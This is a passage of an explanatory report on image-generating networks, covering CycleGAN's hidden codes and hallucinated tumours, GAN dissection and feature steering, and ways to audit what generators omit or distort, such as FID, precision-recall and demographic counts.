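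The pixel loss did better because it compares each output with the correct scan for that patient, so it always penalises adding a tumour to a healthy brain. A model trained with this loss could even translate healthy brains after seeing only slices with tumours, probably because most of each slice was healthy tissue. It failed when it had never seen a tumour, and a hospital could have the same problem with a rare disease. The comparison is a little unfair to CycleGAN, because only CycleGAN trained on source and target scans with different shares of tumours. Its worse result therefore reflects the mismatch in the data as well as the loss, although unpaired data makes such a mismatch easy to create.

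There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The classifier that stood in for a doctor was only 80% accurate. If its errors were evenly spread, it would label a fifth of healthy scans as having tumours even after perfect translation. The trend is better evidence than any single percentage, because the same classifier judged all 33 models and the pixel comparison with the true T1 scans did not use it. The scans were also synthetic, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately skewed the data, calling their most extreme example a caricature.

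Milder imbalance is common, though. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 publications on adversarial training in cancer imaging and lists a high imbalance between healthy and sick subjects among the field's difficulties. A team that takes its FLAIR scans from a screening programme and its T1 scans from a cancer ward would reproduce much of the experiment by accident, which is one reason to record the make-up of training data.

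Some developers now use the effect deliberately. *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection* describes an unmodified CycleGAN that helps train detection software. It is trained on normal and suspicious patches of mammograms, and one of its generators adds lesions while the other removes them.

### Why the training figures gave no warning

In both experiments the outputs met the training objective, or nearly did, and looked right. The maps looked like real maps, and the model could reconstruct the photographs from them. The scans looked like real T1 scans and had roughly the same share of tumours as the scans used to train the discriminator. A developer who watched the losses fall and glanced at some samples would have had no reason to stop.

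Chu and colleagues discovered the code by comparing the photograph, the map and the reconstruction, and noticing that the reconstruction contained detail the map did not show. Cohen and colleagues could measure the damage because they had the true T1 scan for every test image. A clinic usually doesn't have the true scan, because it would not need a translation if it did.

The difficulty of noticing a model's errors is central to *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), by Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper defines a hallucination as an error that is plausible to whoever uses the output. Older imaging methods leave artefacts such as streaks, which a radiologist can recognise and trace to the scanner, but it may be impossible to identify every hallucinated feature without a reference image. In one example, a model that sharpened a low-resolution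 CT scan added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots, which became evident only when the result was compared with the full scan. Some hallucinations can be predicted without inspecting the output. If a disease is absent from the training data and the model then translates a scan of a patient who has it, "hallucinations must be expected", according to the paper.

### Blocking the hidden code

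Since a little noise destroys the code, an obvious remedy is to disturb the image before the return trip, so that a generator gains nothing from a faint pattern. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes attempts to do this in a face editor. The hidden information survived flipping, rotating, shifting and recolouring the images. Random noise helped somewhat, but the faces lost their rich detail.

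Utz, Weise and colleagues tried a more selective method in *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023). They used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images. The drawings then serve as the answer key for software that learns to find nuclei in real images. If the generator hides nuclei instead of showing them, the answer key no longer matches the image. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator rebuilt the original drawing, with all its nuclei, almost perfectly.

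Their remedy splits each generated image into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does, and deletes the finest half before the image is translated back. To compare this filter with added noise and with a denoising network, they trained nucleus-finding software on the artificial images from each method and tested it on real ones. Precision is the share of reported nuclei that were real, recall is the share of real nuclei that the software found, and F1 combines the two.

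| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
| Filter | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% |
| Added noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% |

The filter and the denoiser perform about equally here. When a match required closer agreement on each nucleus's outline, the filter scored an F1 of 67.4%, compared with 62.4% for the denoiser and 43.3% for plain CycleGAN. On a second, more uniform collection, the filter beat plain CycleGAN by only 2 points on the looser test. Added noise gave erratic results from run to run, which Utz and colleagues attribute to less stable training.

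The filter cannot distinguish a code from genuine fine detail, such as small bright spots inside a nucleus, so it removes both from the return trip. More importantly, the generated images still did not match the original drawings. The rebuilt drawings did match the generated images, so Utz and colleagues could use them as the answer key. This was an improvement because the round trip became a usable check on what the image contained, but a patient's scan could still lose a tumour in the first translation.

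### Keeping invented features out

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the generator an open place to store the extra information, such as a fourth channel alongside the map's three colour channels. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) develop a similar idea and apply it to both problems. They argue that when one kind of image contains things with no counterpart in the other, the generator can satisfy the cycle loss only by hiding a code, so developers may as well use it.

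Place names appear on maps but not in aerial photographs. An ordinary CycleGAN trained to turn photographs into maps adds made-up names, because its discriminator is trained to tell generated maps from real ones, which have names. During training, StegoGAN separates out the information in a real map that has no counterpart in a photograph and passes it to the photo-to-map generator through an internal channel. The generator can then use the real map's names to get past the discriminator, so training doesn't reward it for making up its own. In normal use the channel is empty, and the maps have no names.

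Wu and colleagues repeated the tumour experiment with a less extreme mixture. All the source scans were healthy, 60% of the target scans had tumours, and the test used 335 healthy brains, so any tumour in the output was false. An automatic detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's translations, 15.1 for the best of the other existing methods and 1.1 for StegoGAN. In another test, the aerial photographs contained no highways but up to 65% of the training maps did. Every other method drew more false highways as that share rose, while StegoGAN drew none.

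The method requires an extra network and two more settings to tune by hand. One of these settings complicates oversight. According to Wu and colleagues, raising it makes the images look better but lets through more invented features, so a developer who tuned it by eye could easily make the images less accurate.

Another approach adds a loss that penalises changes to structure. In 2025, *Generation of multimodal realistic computational phantoms as a test-bed* reported using CycleGANs to make artificial CT and MRI scans from a digital model of the body. Heavily weighting the losses that compare brightness and edges preserved the anatomy but made the textures less realistic. Developers have to balance anatomical accuracy against realism, and training against the discriminator favours realism.

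Training on matched pairs helps more directly. *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis*, from 2026, reports that a CycleGAN trained on paired scans produced minimal hallucinations, based on visual inspection. But CycleGAN was designed to work without pairs, and Cohen and colleagues' conditional GAN still showed some bias when trained on them.

### Does the problem persist?

It does, at least for invented features. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, tested methods that turn daytime street photographs into night-time ones. Developers of driving software want these pictures because they can reuse the labels from the daytime originals. For each method, Li and colleagues trained an object detector on real daytime photographs plus the method's translations, then tested it on 3,929 real night photographs. The scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect.

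| Training pictures | Traffic lights | All nine object types |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime photographs only | 8.28 | 13.75 |
| With CycleGAN translations | 4.60 | 13.16 |
| With Cycle-Diffusion translations | 4.91 | 13.62 |
| With Li and colleagues' translations | 8.55 | 17.40 |
| Real night photographs | 11.93 | 17.86 |

Adding CycleGAN's night pictures to daytime photographs nearly halved the detector's score for traffic lights. All ten existing methods in the test lowered this score. Li and colleagues explain that night scenes are full of lights, so a discriminator treats lights as part of the night-time style, and generators add false signals and headlights to match. The reused labels do not mark these additions, so the detector learns to treat things that look like traffic lights as background. Cycle-Diffusion, which is built on diffusion models, did almost as badly, so discriminators are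 not the only cause and replacing them may not solve the problem.

Li and colleagues' own method keeps the discriminator but gives it a second task, marking which pixels look like a labelled type of object. Training then penalises the generator for any such pixels outside the labelled objects. A further loss pushes the remaining false features away from the typical appearance of those objects. The score for traffic lights rose above the daytime-only score only when both the penalty and the further loss were used, and then only slightly. The method also requires people to label the objects in the training photographs, and it protects only the types they labelled, so it would not penalise an invented pothole.

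The hidden code has received less attention recently. Utz and colleagues found it in the standard CycleGAN in 2023. The standard cycle loss still rewards it, so current systems that use that loss without a countermeasure presumably have it too. Other researchers are trying to do without adversarial training. *PRISM* (2026), which presents one such method, calls unpaired translation "fundamentally under-constrained" and identifies the main difficulty as controlling what changes and what stays the same in each image.

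In medicine, Granstedt and colleagues conclude that several of the methods they discuss reduce hallucinations, but none prevents them. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) still lists distribution matching and biased data as causes, and calls for standard ways to identify and measure the errors.

Researchers still use CycleGAN for brain scans. *Fine-Tuning Cycle-GAN for Domain Adaptation of MRI Images* (2026) reports that an improved version produced fewer hallucinated artefacts, based on visual inspection. The study also compared images numerically, but two of its three measures use only the overall mix of brightness levels, which would stay the same if a tumour moved to the other side of the brain. Visual inspection can also miss errors, since some false tumours in the translated scans published by Cohen and colleagues were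 hard enough to spot that they marked them with red arrows.

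## How far can a finished generator be understood and controlled?

Chu and colleagues found CycleGAN's hidden code by comparing images. Anyone who has a generator's files can also inspect every intermediate number the network computes, but it is hard to know what those numbers mean. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made an early systematic attempt to interpret them. They located the parts of a generator that draw particular objects, switched those parts off and on, and recorded how the pictures changed.

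### Finding the part that draws trees

They studied Progressive GAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN, in versions trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. It builds a picture through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (512 in the layer they examined most closely), and each unit produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how active it is in each part of the picture. The method has five steps:

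1. Generate 1,000 pictures and record one unit's grid for each.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture and keep only the areas where activity passes a threshold.
3. Run the pictures through a separate network that labels regions as tree, door, sofa and so on.
4. Compare the unit's areas with those of each label, dividing the overlap by the total area that either covers. Name the unit after the best match if the score exceeds 0.05.
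5. Set the unit to zero, generate the same pictures again and measure how much of the object remains. Then set it to a high value and see whether the object appears.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, tables cover 150, and 60 pixels belong to both. The score is the 60 shared pixels divided by the 190 that belong to either, or 0.32. One real unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, shape and viewing angle.

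The last step matters because a unit could be active wherever there are trees without contributing to them. Objects tend to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues searched for the set with the largest combined effect and usually switched 20 units at a time.

Switching off the tree units in the church generator removed trees and left the buildings intact. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units was enough to remove most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows were equally hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that objects are harder to remove when they appear in nearly every training photograph of a type of room, as chairs do in conference rooms and windows do in bedrooms.

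When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a single point in a church scene, a door appeared if the point was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The door's size, angle and style suited the building. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently cancelled the change there, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how.

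The method also repaired visible faults. In about ten minutes, a person looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units associated with obvious defects. Switching these off improved an automatic quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for pictures made with the random units off. The automatic scores come from pictures in which the faulty units were especially active, so the improvement in ordinary output was probably smaller.

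Most units remained unnamed. When workers described the 512 units of a living-room generator, only 201 units had a word that at least half of their descriptions agreed on. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. One unit consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of a picture, but got no label because the labelling network had no category for them.

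### Making a face older

Someone who only wants an older face can change the latent code and leave the units alone. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and had another network score their apparent age. They took the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of them to fit a flat boundary between old and young. The age direction, n, runs at right angles to that boundary, and the edit is

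new code = old code + α·n

where a larger α gives an older face and a negative one a younger face. The boundary correctly sorted 97.9% of the clear cases held back for testing, but only 75.3% of all the faces. Shen and colleagues found directions for smiling, gender, glasses and the angle of the head in the same way.

These directions can be entangled, meaning that changing one attribute also changes another. One face became male as it was made older. The age and male directions overlapped by 0.49, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, so moving a face three units towards old also moved it about one and a half units towards male. Age overlapped with glasses by 0.38, but smiling was nearly independent of the other attributes. Shen and colleagues attribute these overlaps partly to the training portraits, in which older men wear glasses more often.

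A simple correction is to subtract 0.49 times the gender direction from the age direction. By this measure, gender stays constant along the resulting direction. The correction worked on Progressive GAN. StyleGAN converts its latent code into a second, intermediate code, and there the correction failed in one case because the age direction itself included glasses, even though its calculated overlap with the glasses direction was almost zero. A developer who checked only the overlap would have missed the glasses that appeared in the images.

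Shen and colleagues' edited faces also stopped looking like the same person when moved more than about five units from the boundary. Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, used two face-recognition systems to estimate how far a face can move along an age direction in StyleGAN2 before the software stops matching it to the original. *PolyGandr* (2026) concludes more generally from such work that straight-line edits are valid only locally and that how well they work depends on the model.

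### Offert's two kinds of opacity

In *Latent Deep Space*, the media scholar Fabian Offert (2021) argues that tracing a GAN's computations would not be enough to understand its images. Like other neural networks, GANs are technically opaque, because people cannot easily follow how they work. Offert adds that they are also epistemically opaque, because an image appears to show the object under study but hides how much of it comes from the training data.

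Offert's main example is GalaxyGAN, which removes noise from telescope images. The noise has destroyed some of the information, so the network fills the gaps using what it learned from other galaxies. Its developers acknowledged that it fails on rare objects that were scarce or absent in its training data. Noise is visible in an ordinary photograph, but the GAN replaces it with plausible detail, and training leaves no list of the features that were lost. GANs therefore "fail silently", in Offert's words, and when scientists use one as an instrument, "what there is to know is what is already known".

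Offert's point about silent failure seems right, and he supports it with Cohen and colleagues' false tumours. But he goes too far in claiming that looking at galaxies with a GAN means looking only into its latent space. GalaxyGAN starts from a photograph of a particular galaxy, which also shapes the result, and Offert accepts that it performed well in its developers' tests. The problem is also not limited to GANs, and Offert ends by tracing it to learning from examples in general.

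In a footnote, Offert mentions Bau and colleagues' techniques as a possible mitigation. They reduce technical opacity, since they can identify which units draw doors and which cause certain visible faults. They can also expose some of the assumptions that Offert calls concealed. For example, someone who knows that the bedroom generator nearly always draws windows has good reason not to treat a window in its output as evidence about a real room.

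Dissection cannot establish whether a particular detail is true, because it compares units with labels on the generator's own pictures. Suppose a hospital dissected one of Cohen and colleagues' scan translators and found the units that draw tumours. Switching them off would remove real tumours along with invented ones. Dissection also cannot identify a unit for something the generator never draws, and its labelling network would probably miss a faint code like CycleGAN's.

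### Do these methods work on newer generators?

Researchers have adapted the approach to fast image models whose training used a discriminator. They mostly look for patterns of activity across many units, because a single unit in these models often responds to several unrelated things. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, which *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) lists as a product of adversarial distillation. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a dictionary of 5,120. Adding a pattern in one area of a picture turns that feature on there, and subtracting the pattern turns the feature off. Unlike dissection, this method finds features without labelled image regions.

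Surkov and colleagues tested the features by transferring them from one picture to another, for example from a pig to a rabbit. This worked better than transferring single units or raw activity for eight of nine types of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. The same features also worked in the original, slower SDXL without retraining, which suggests that distillation left much of the model's internal organisation intact.

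Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, went a step further with FLUX Schnell and traced how features influence one another. The model often draws a red stop sign when someone asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues found a feature for red areas and, further back, features that respond to the words "stop sign" and strengthen it. They then suppressed different sets of features for eight prompts of this type, with 30 pictures each, and a person judged the results without knowing which method had produced them:

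| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three found by tracing | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Tracing did less damage than choosing features that are often active together, but its advantage on colour was not statistically significant. The strawberry disappeared from every picture of a blue strawberry, probably because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. The explanations are also partial. Each covers one feature at one position and one generation step, and for image-side features, named features accounted for only 46% of the total being explained.

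Switching off units can also mislead researchers about what those units do. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including FLUX Schnell and the newer FLUX.2 Klein. Setting a few of the most active channels (the equivalent of units) to zero ruined the pictures, while zeroing the same number of the least active ones made little difference. If a cat disappears when a channel is off, the channel may be carrying much of the picture rather than anything specific to cats, so researchers need to check what else disappears.

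According to *LatentGandr* (2026), simple latent directions correspond less closely to meaningful changes in diffusion models than in GANs. Developers can instead train extra controls. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) does this with SliderSpace, a method that produces named sliders and also works with FLUX.

All these experiments used models with public weights. Outsiders cannot repeat them on a proprietary service, and *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) notes that this kind of inspection is largely impossible with general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5.

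### Control over what?

Editing a face controls one output. Switching off the units that produce trees in a generator, or narrowing its latent codes with the truncation trick, controls the range of possible outputs. Choosing the training data and objective, or training the model further, controls what it learned. How much of each kind of control a person has depends on their role and on whether they have the model's files. In EU law, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Here, a user is someone who only asks for pictures.

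| Who | One output | Range of possible outputs | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of an online service | Can edit, retry or discard it | Only through settings the service offers | None |
| Deployer using an online service | Can edit, retry or discard it | Can restrict requests and filter results | Little, unless the provider offers further training |
| Deployer with the model's files | Can also change features during generation | Can switch features off for every picture | Can train it further, but not undo the original choice of data |
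| Provider | Only on systems it runs | Before release, and afterwards on systems it runs | Can change the data or objective and retrain |

If a generator keeps putting windows in bedrooms, a user can request new pictures until one has no window. A deployer with the model's files can suppress the units associated with windows, but in Bau and colleagues' tests this often left smaller windows or put paintings in their place. The provider can add photographs of windowless bedrooms to the training data and retrain the model. A provider that built its product on another company's model has less control because it may not have the original data.

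Switching off a feature also doesn't remove it from the model. Anyone with the files can switch it back on. Mazur and colleagues warn that the same technique could add or remove content against a provider's wishes, though they point out that people with this access can already retrain the model. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX Schnell, released the model for download under a licence that permits commercial use. Deployers therefore have far more control than an online service would give them, but the company cannot correct the copies they have already downloaded.

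## How can an auditor find out what a generator leaves out or distorts?

*GAN Dissection* shows how to stop a generator of church pictures from drawing trees, but the method depends on first seeing trees in those pictures. An auditor looking for something the generator never draws has no such starting point. If the generator never puts people outside the church, every picture can still look like a flawless photograph of a church with nobody outside.

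Looking at more pictures helps only up to a point. Suppose 2% of the real photographs show a wedding party. Even a faithful generator would produce no weddings in about 13% of batches of 100 pictures. The auditor would need about 150 pictures to bring that chance below 5%, and would also have to think of checking for weddings.

A mode is a cluster of similar items in the data, such as churches with weddings. In severe mode collapse, nearly every latent code produces much the same picture. Milder cases are harder to notice because a few kinds of picture are missing and the rest look normal.

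These gaps can persist through training because the generator learns only from the scores of its own outputs. If it never made a wedding picture, a perfect discriminator would give any wedding picture a score of 1, but the generator would get little indication of what it was missing because it had no such output to be scored. Real discriminators also have limited capacity, and according to *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), theoretical work has shown that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect missing modes. The paper adds that a model can easily make plausible pictures by devoting all its capacity to a few modes.

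### Counting duplicates

In a room of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same reasoning to estimate how many different pictures a generator makes:

1. Generate a batch of s pictures at random.
2. Let software find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Let a person look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
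4. Repeat with new batches to see how often a batch of that size contains a duplicate.

Two pictures count as duplicates if a person would call them the same picture, even if their pixels differ. A batch of 400 pictures contains 79,800 pairs, so software saves the person checking for duplicates nearly all the work. The person is still needed because a change of lighting or pose can mislead the software.

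If the generator makes N different pictures, all equally likely, the chance of at least one duplicate is about

1 − exp(−s² / (2N))

Setting this to 50% gives N = s² / (2 ln 2), or about 0.72 × s². If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, N is about 115,000. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate s², which gives 160,000.

They tested two kinds of face generator in detail: DCGAN, an early and widely used design, and ALI, which also trains a network to turn pictures back into latent codes. They then tested a Stacked GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The estimates of N below use the formula above.

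| Generator | Batch size for a 50% chance of a duplicate | Estimated N | Real pictures in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | about 400 | 115,000 | over 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | about 1,000 | 720,000 | over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 50 | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats | 100 | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, ships | 500 | 180,000 | 6,000 |

Faces vary in expression, hair, lighting and much else, so even 720,000 is a small number. The Stacked GAN's results also differ by a factor of 100 between cars and ships, and a single estimate for the whole generator would hide that difference. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the fault was a lack of variety rather than copying, and the two faults require different tests.

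Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The variety of generated pictures grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but the result fits the theory that a generator can fool a small discriminator with fewer distinct pictures.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the generator makes a few pictures far too often. Suppose one picture accounts for 10% of the outputs and the other 90% never repeat. A batch of 20 then has a 61% chance of containing that picture at least twice, and the formula would put the number of different pictures at about 200. Arora and Zhang point out that such overproduction is itself a fault. They found a similar problem in a generator of bedroom pictures, where 43 of 900 pictures had the same pattern of noise. The closest pairs came from these corrupted pictures,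 and once Arora and Zhang set them aside, even the most similar remaining pictures did not look alike. They called the bedroom results inconclusive.

The test also needs sharp pictures. Arora and Zhang tried it on variational autoencoders, an older type of generator that trains without a discriminator, but the faces were too blurred for a person to tell whether two were the same. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaces the human judge with a face-recognition network and estimates that its generator can make about 60,000 faces, three times the size of its training set. This makes the test less work, but the estimate depends on how similar two faces must be for the network to count them as the same.

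An outsider can run the birthday test on any service that returns random outputs, without access to the model's files or training data. The test gives a rough idea of how varied the outputs are, but doesn't show what is missing.

### FID, precision and recall

Most developers rely instead on automatic scores, most often the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. Software runs real and generated pictures through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal activity as a list of numbers, or features, for each picture. The score is

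FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r stands for real and g for generated. μ is the average of each feature. Σ is the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. A score of 0 means that the averages and covariances are identical.

With only one feature, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in spreads (standard deviations). Suppose the feature averages 5 in real pictures, with a spread of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and the right spread gets an FID of 1, and so does a generator with the right average and a spread of 1. They get the same score even though the first makes pictures that are systematically off and the second makes pictures that are too alike.

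A generator can get a perfect score and still differ from the real pictures. If the feature is 3 in half of the real pictures and 7 in the other half, its average is 5 and its spread is 2. A generator that produces 5 three-quarters of the time, and 1 or 9 equally often the rest of the time, has the same average and spread. Its FID is therefore 0, although it never produces a value found in a real picture.

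Precision and recall measure distortions and omissions separately. *CADMA* (2026) describes precision as the share of generated samples that are realistic, and recall as how well the samples cover the variation in the real data. In the common version, the software draws a boundary around each real picture that extends to, for example, its third-nearest real neighbour, as measured by Inception's features. An output inside any of these boundaries counts as realistic. For recall, the software draws the boundaries around the outputs instead and counts the real pictures that fall inside.

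If 30% of real church photographs show people and a generator never draws any, its precision could be 100% while its recall is about 70%. The auditor would know that something is missing, but not that it is people. Unusual pictures can distort both measures. A real photograph unlike any other has distant neighbours and so a very wide boundary, and poor outputs that fall inside it count as realistic. *CADMA* lists later versions of the measures that try to correct such problems.

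### Do the scores agree with people?

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared automatic scores with people's ability to tell generated pictures from real ones. The human error rate is the share of judgements people got wrong, so 50% would be no better than guessing. The scores below use features from DINOv2, a newer network than Inception. Four of the models are GANs, but the first, RESFLOW, is not.

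| Model | Human error rate | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESFLOW | 9% | 1,301 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| WGAN-GP | 17% | 1,089 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| LOGAN | 21% | 882 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| BigGAN | 39% | 327 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 39% | 306 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The Fréchet distance ranks these models much as people did, but precision ranks them in almost the opposite order. RESFLOW has the highest precision, yet people correctly judged 91% of the pictures they saw. An auditor who relied on precision alone would choose the least convincing model.

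How well a score agrees with human judgement depends heavily on the features it uses. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that, in the same study, scores based on DINOv2 agreed best with people for almost every measure, while those based on another network, SimCLRv2, hardly agreed at all. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) adds that FID rated diffusion models' faces lower than people did. One likely reason is that FID's network, Inception, was trained on ImageNet, a collection organised by types of object and very different from a set of portraits.

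FID is still the most popular score, but recent models score so closely that it often can't rank them usefully. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, with DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model. Their FIDs are similar, at 2.09 and 1.92. The paper also measures how far outputs are from the real pictures (fidelity) and how far real pictures are from the outputs (coverage). Lower is better for both. StyleGAN-XL scores 76.17 for fidelity and 62.56 for coverage, while DiT-XL/2 scores 58.00 and 53.91. A developer who compared only their FIDs would see almost none of this difference.

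*APEX* (2026) describes how evaluators moved from Inception to CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. *Open Evaluation Agent* (2026) mentions benchmarks such as VBench, which scores video generators on several separate abilities, and language models used as judges. It criticises the usual methods because they run a fixed set of tests instead of using early results to decide what to examine next. That criticism applies especially to omissions, since a fixed test can find only the gaps its designers thought of.

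None of the replacements is fully reliable. *Position* (2025) tested measures of fidelity and diversity with simple sanity checks, each with an exact pass mark, and every measure failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes two new measures in response and applies the same checks to them. It also reran the original code and got seven results that differed from the published ones because the random starting points were different. A developer who reports such a score should therefore also report how much it varies between runs.

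### Which objects are missing?

An auditor can look for what a generator leaves out by comparing how much area each named type of object covers in generated and real pictures. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object types. They compared the average area each type covered in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones.

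The church generator's images contained too few people, cars and fences. A Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms left out many people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN matched real bedrooms much better, but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. A developer can act on these findings, for example by checking whether the training photographs contain enough wardrobes.

Bau and colleagues also applied the FID formula to the object areas instead of Inception's features. For models trained on bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (an older GAN), 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so sampling alone could account for about that much of a score. StyleGAN's gaps were therefore small but probably not due only to sampling.

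The area counts cannot show whether a generator rarely draws people or cannot draw them at all. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest pictures that the generator's later layers could produce. Every output passes through those layers, so the generator cannot draw anything that they cannot. The search reproduced the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, which suggests that large differences from a real photograph come from the generator and not from a poor search. However, the search could still work less well on real photographs than on generated ones.

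Large human figures disappeared completely from the reconstructed church scenes. Bau and colleagues had expected that difficult objects might come out distorted, which a reviewer could notice, but the generator omitted them. Rarity does not fully explain the omissions, because people were more common in the training photographs than some objects the generator did draw, such as fountains.

Anyone with enough outputs and a suitable set of real pictures can compare object areas, but the reconstruction test requires the model's files. Like dissection, the comparison misses any type of object that the labelling network has no label for.

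### Which people are missing?

Omissions matter more when a generator leaves out people from a particular group. Mode collapse can worsen an imbalance in the training data. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Imperfect ImaGANation* with 17,245 small portraits of engineering professors, most of them white men, from leading American universities.

Jain and colleagues trained DCGAN and Progressive GAN three times each and took 50 faces from each run. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether these faces, and 50 of the originals, had mostly masculine or feminine features and whether the skin was white. The majority vote decided each label. As a second check, the researchers used Microsoft's face-analysis software to classify 5,000 real faces and 5,000 from each generator by gender.

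| Faces | Feminine, by human vote | Non-white, by human vote | Female, by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original portraits | 20% | 24% | 16.5% |
| DCGAN | 6.67% | 1.33% | 11.8% |
| Progressive GAN | No clear fall | 11.33% | 14.8% |

Human workers voted on 150 faces generated by DCGAN and classified only 2 as non-white. They also agreed less often about its feminine and non-white faces, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that these were of lower quality. Someone using the pictures to enlarge a training set would therefore add fewer and worse examples of groups that were already scarce.

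The 24% figure comes from only 12 faces out of 50, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. DCGAN's result is too extreme for this uncertainty to matter much, but Progressive GAN's fall to 11.33% is less certain. By the software's count, its share of women fell by only 1.7 points. A third method, AdaGAN, was designed to reduce mode collapse, yet the software classified only 3.9% of its faces as female. Its pictures were also so poor that the software could not classify 11.8% of them.

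Jain and colleagues then trained a CycleGAN to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses and smiles, but also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women look more masculine. As in the tumour experiment, the generator changed individual inputs to match the mix in the target collection. In a small test, a Snapchat filter also lightened the skin of five out of six women of colour by one shade, and showed no consistent effect on six white women. The researchers presumed the filter used a GAN, but Snapchat had not confirmed this to them, and twelve faces are too few for a firm conclusion.

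An auditor can repeat this kind of count on any face generator, but has to decide which groups to count and who assigns the labels. Counting only by gender, for example, would have made Progressive GAN look nearly faithful to its data.

### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

In 2020 a public demonstration of PULSE, an upscaling tool, turned a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man. VICE's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem* reports that research engineer Robert Osazuwa Ness reproduced the problem, and that pixelated pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu also came out as white women.

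Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, describe the method. It does not sharpen the blurred photograph directly. It searches StyleGAN for an invented face that would look like the photograph if someone shrank it:

1. Choose a random latent code and generate a face.
2. Shrink the face to the size of the blurred photograph.
3. Measure the difference between the two small pictures.
4. Adjust the code to reduce that difference, and repeat for 100 steps.

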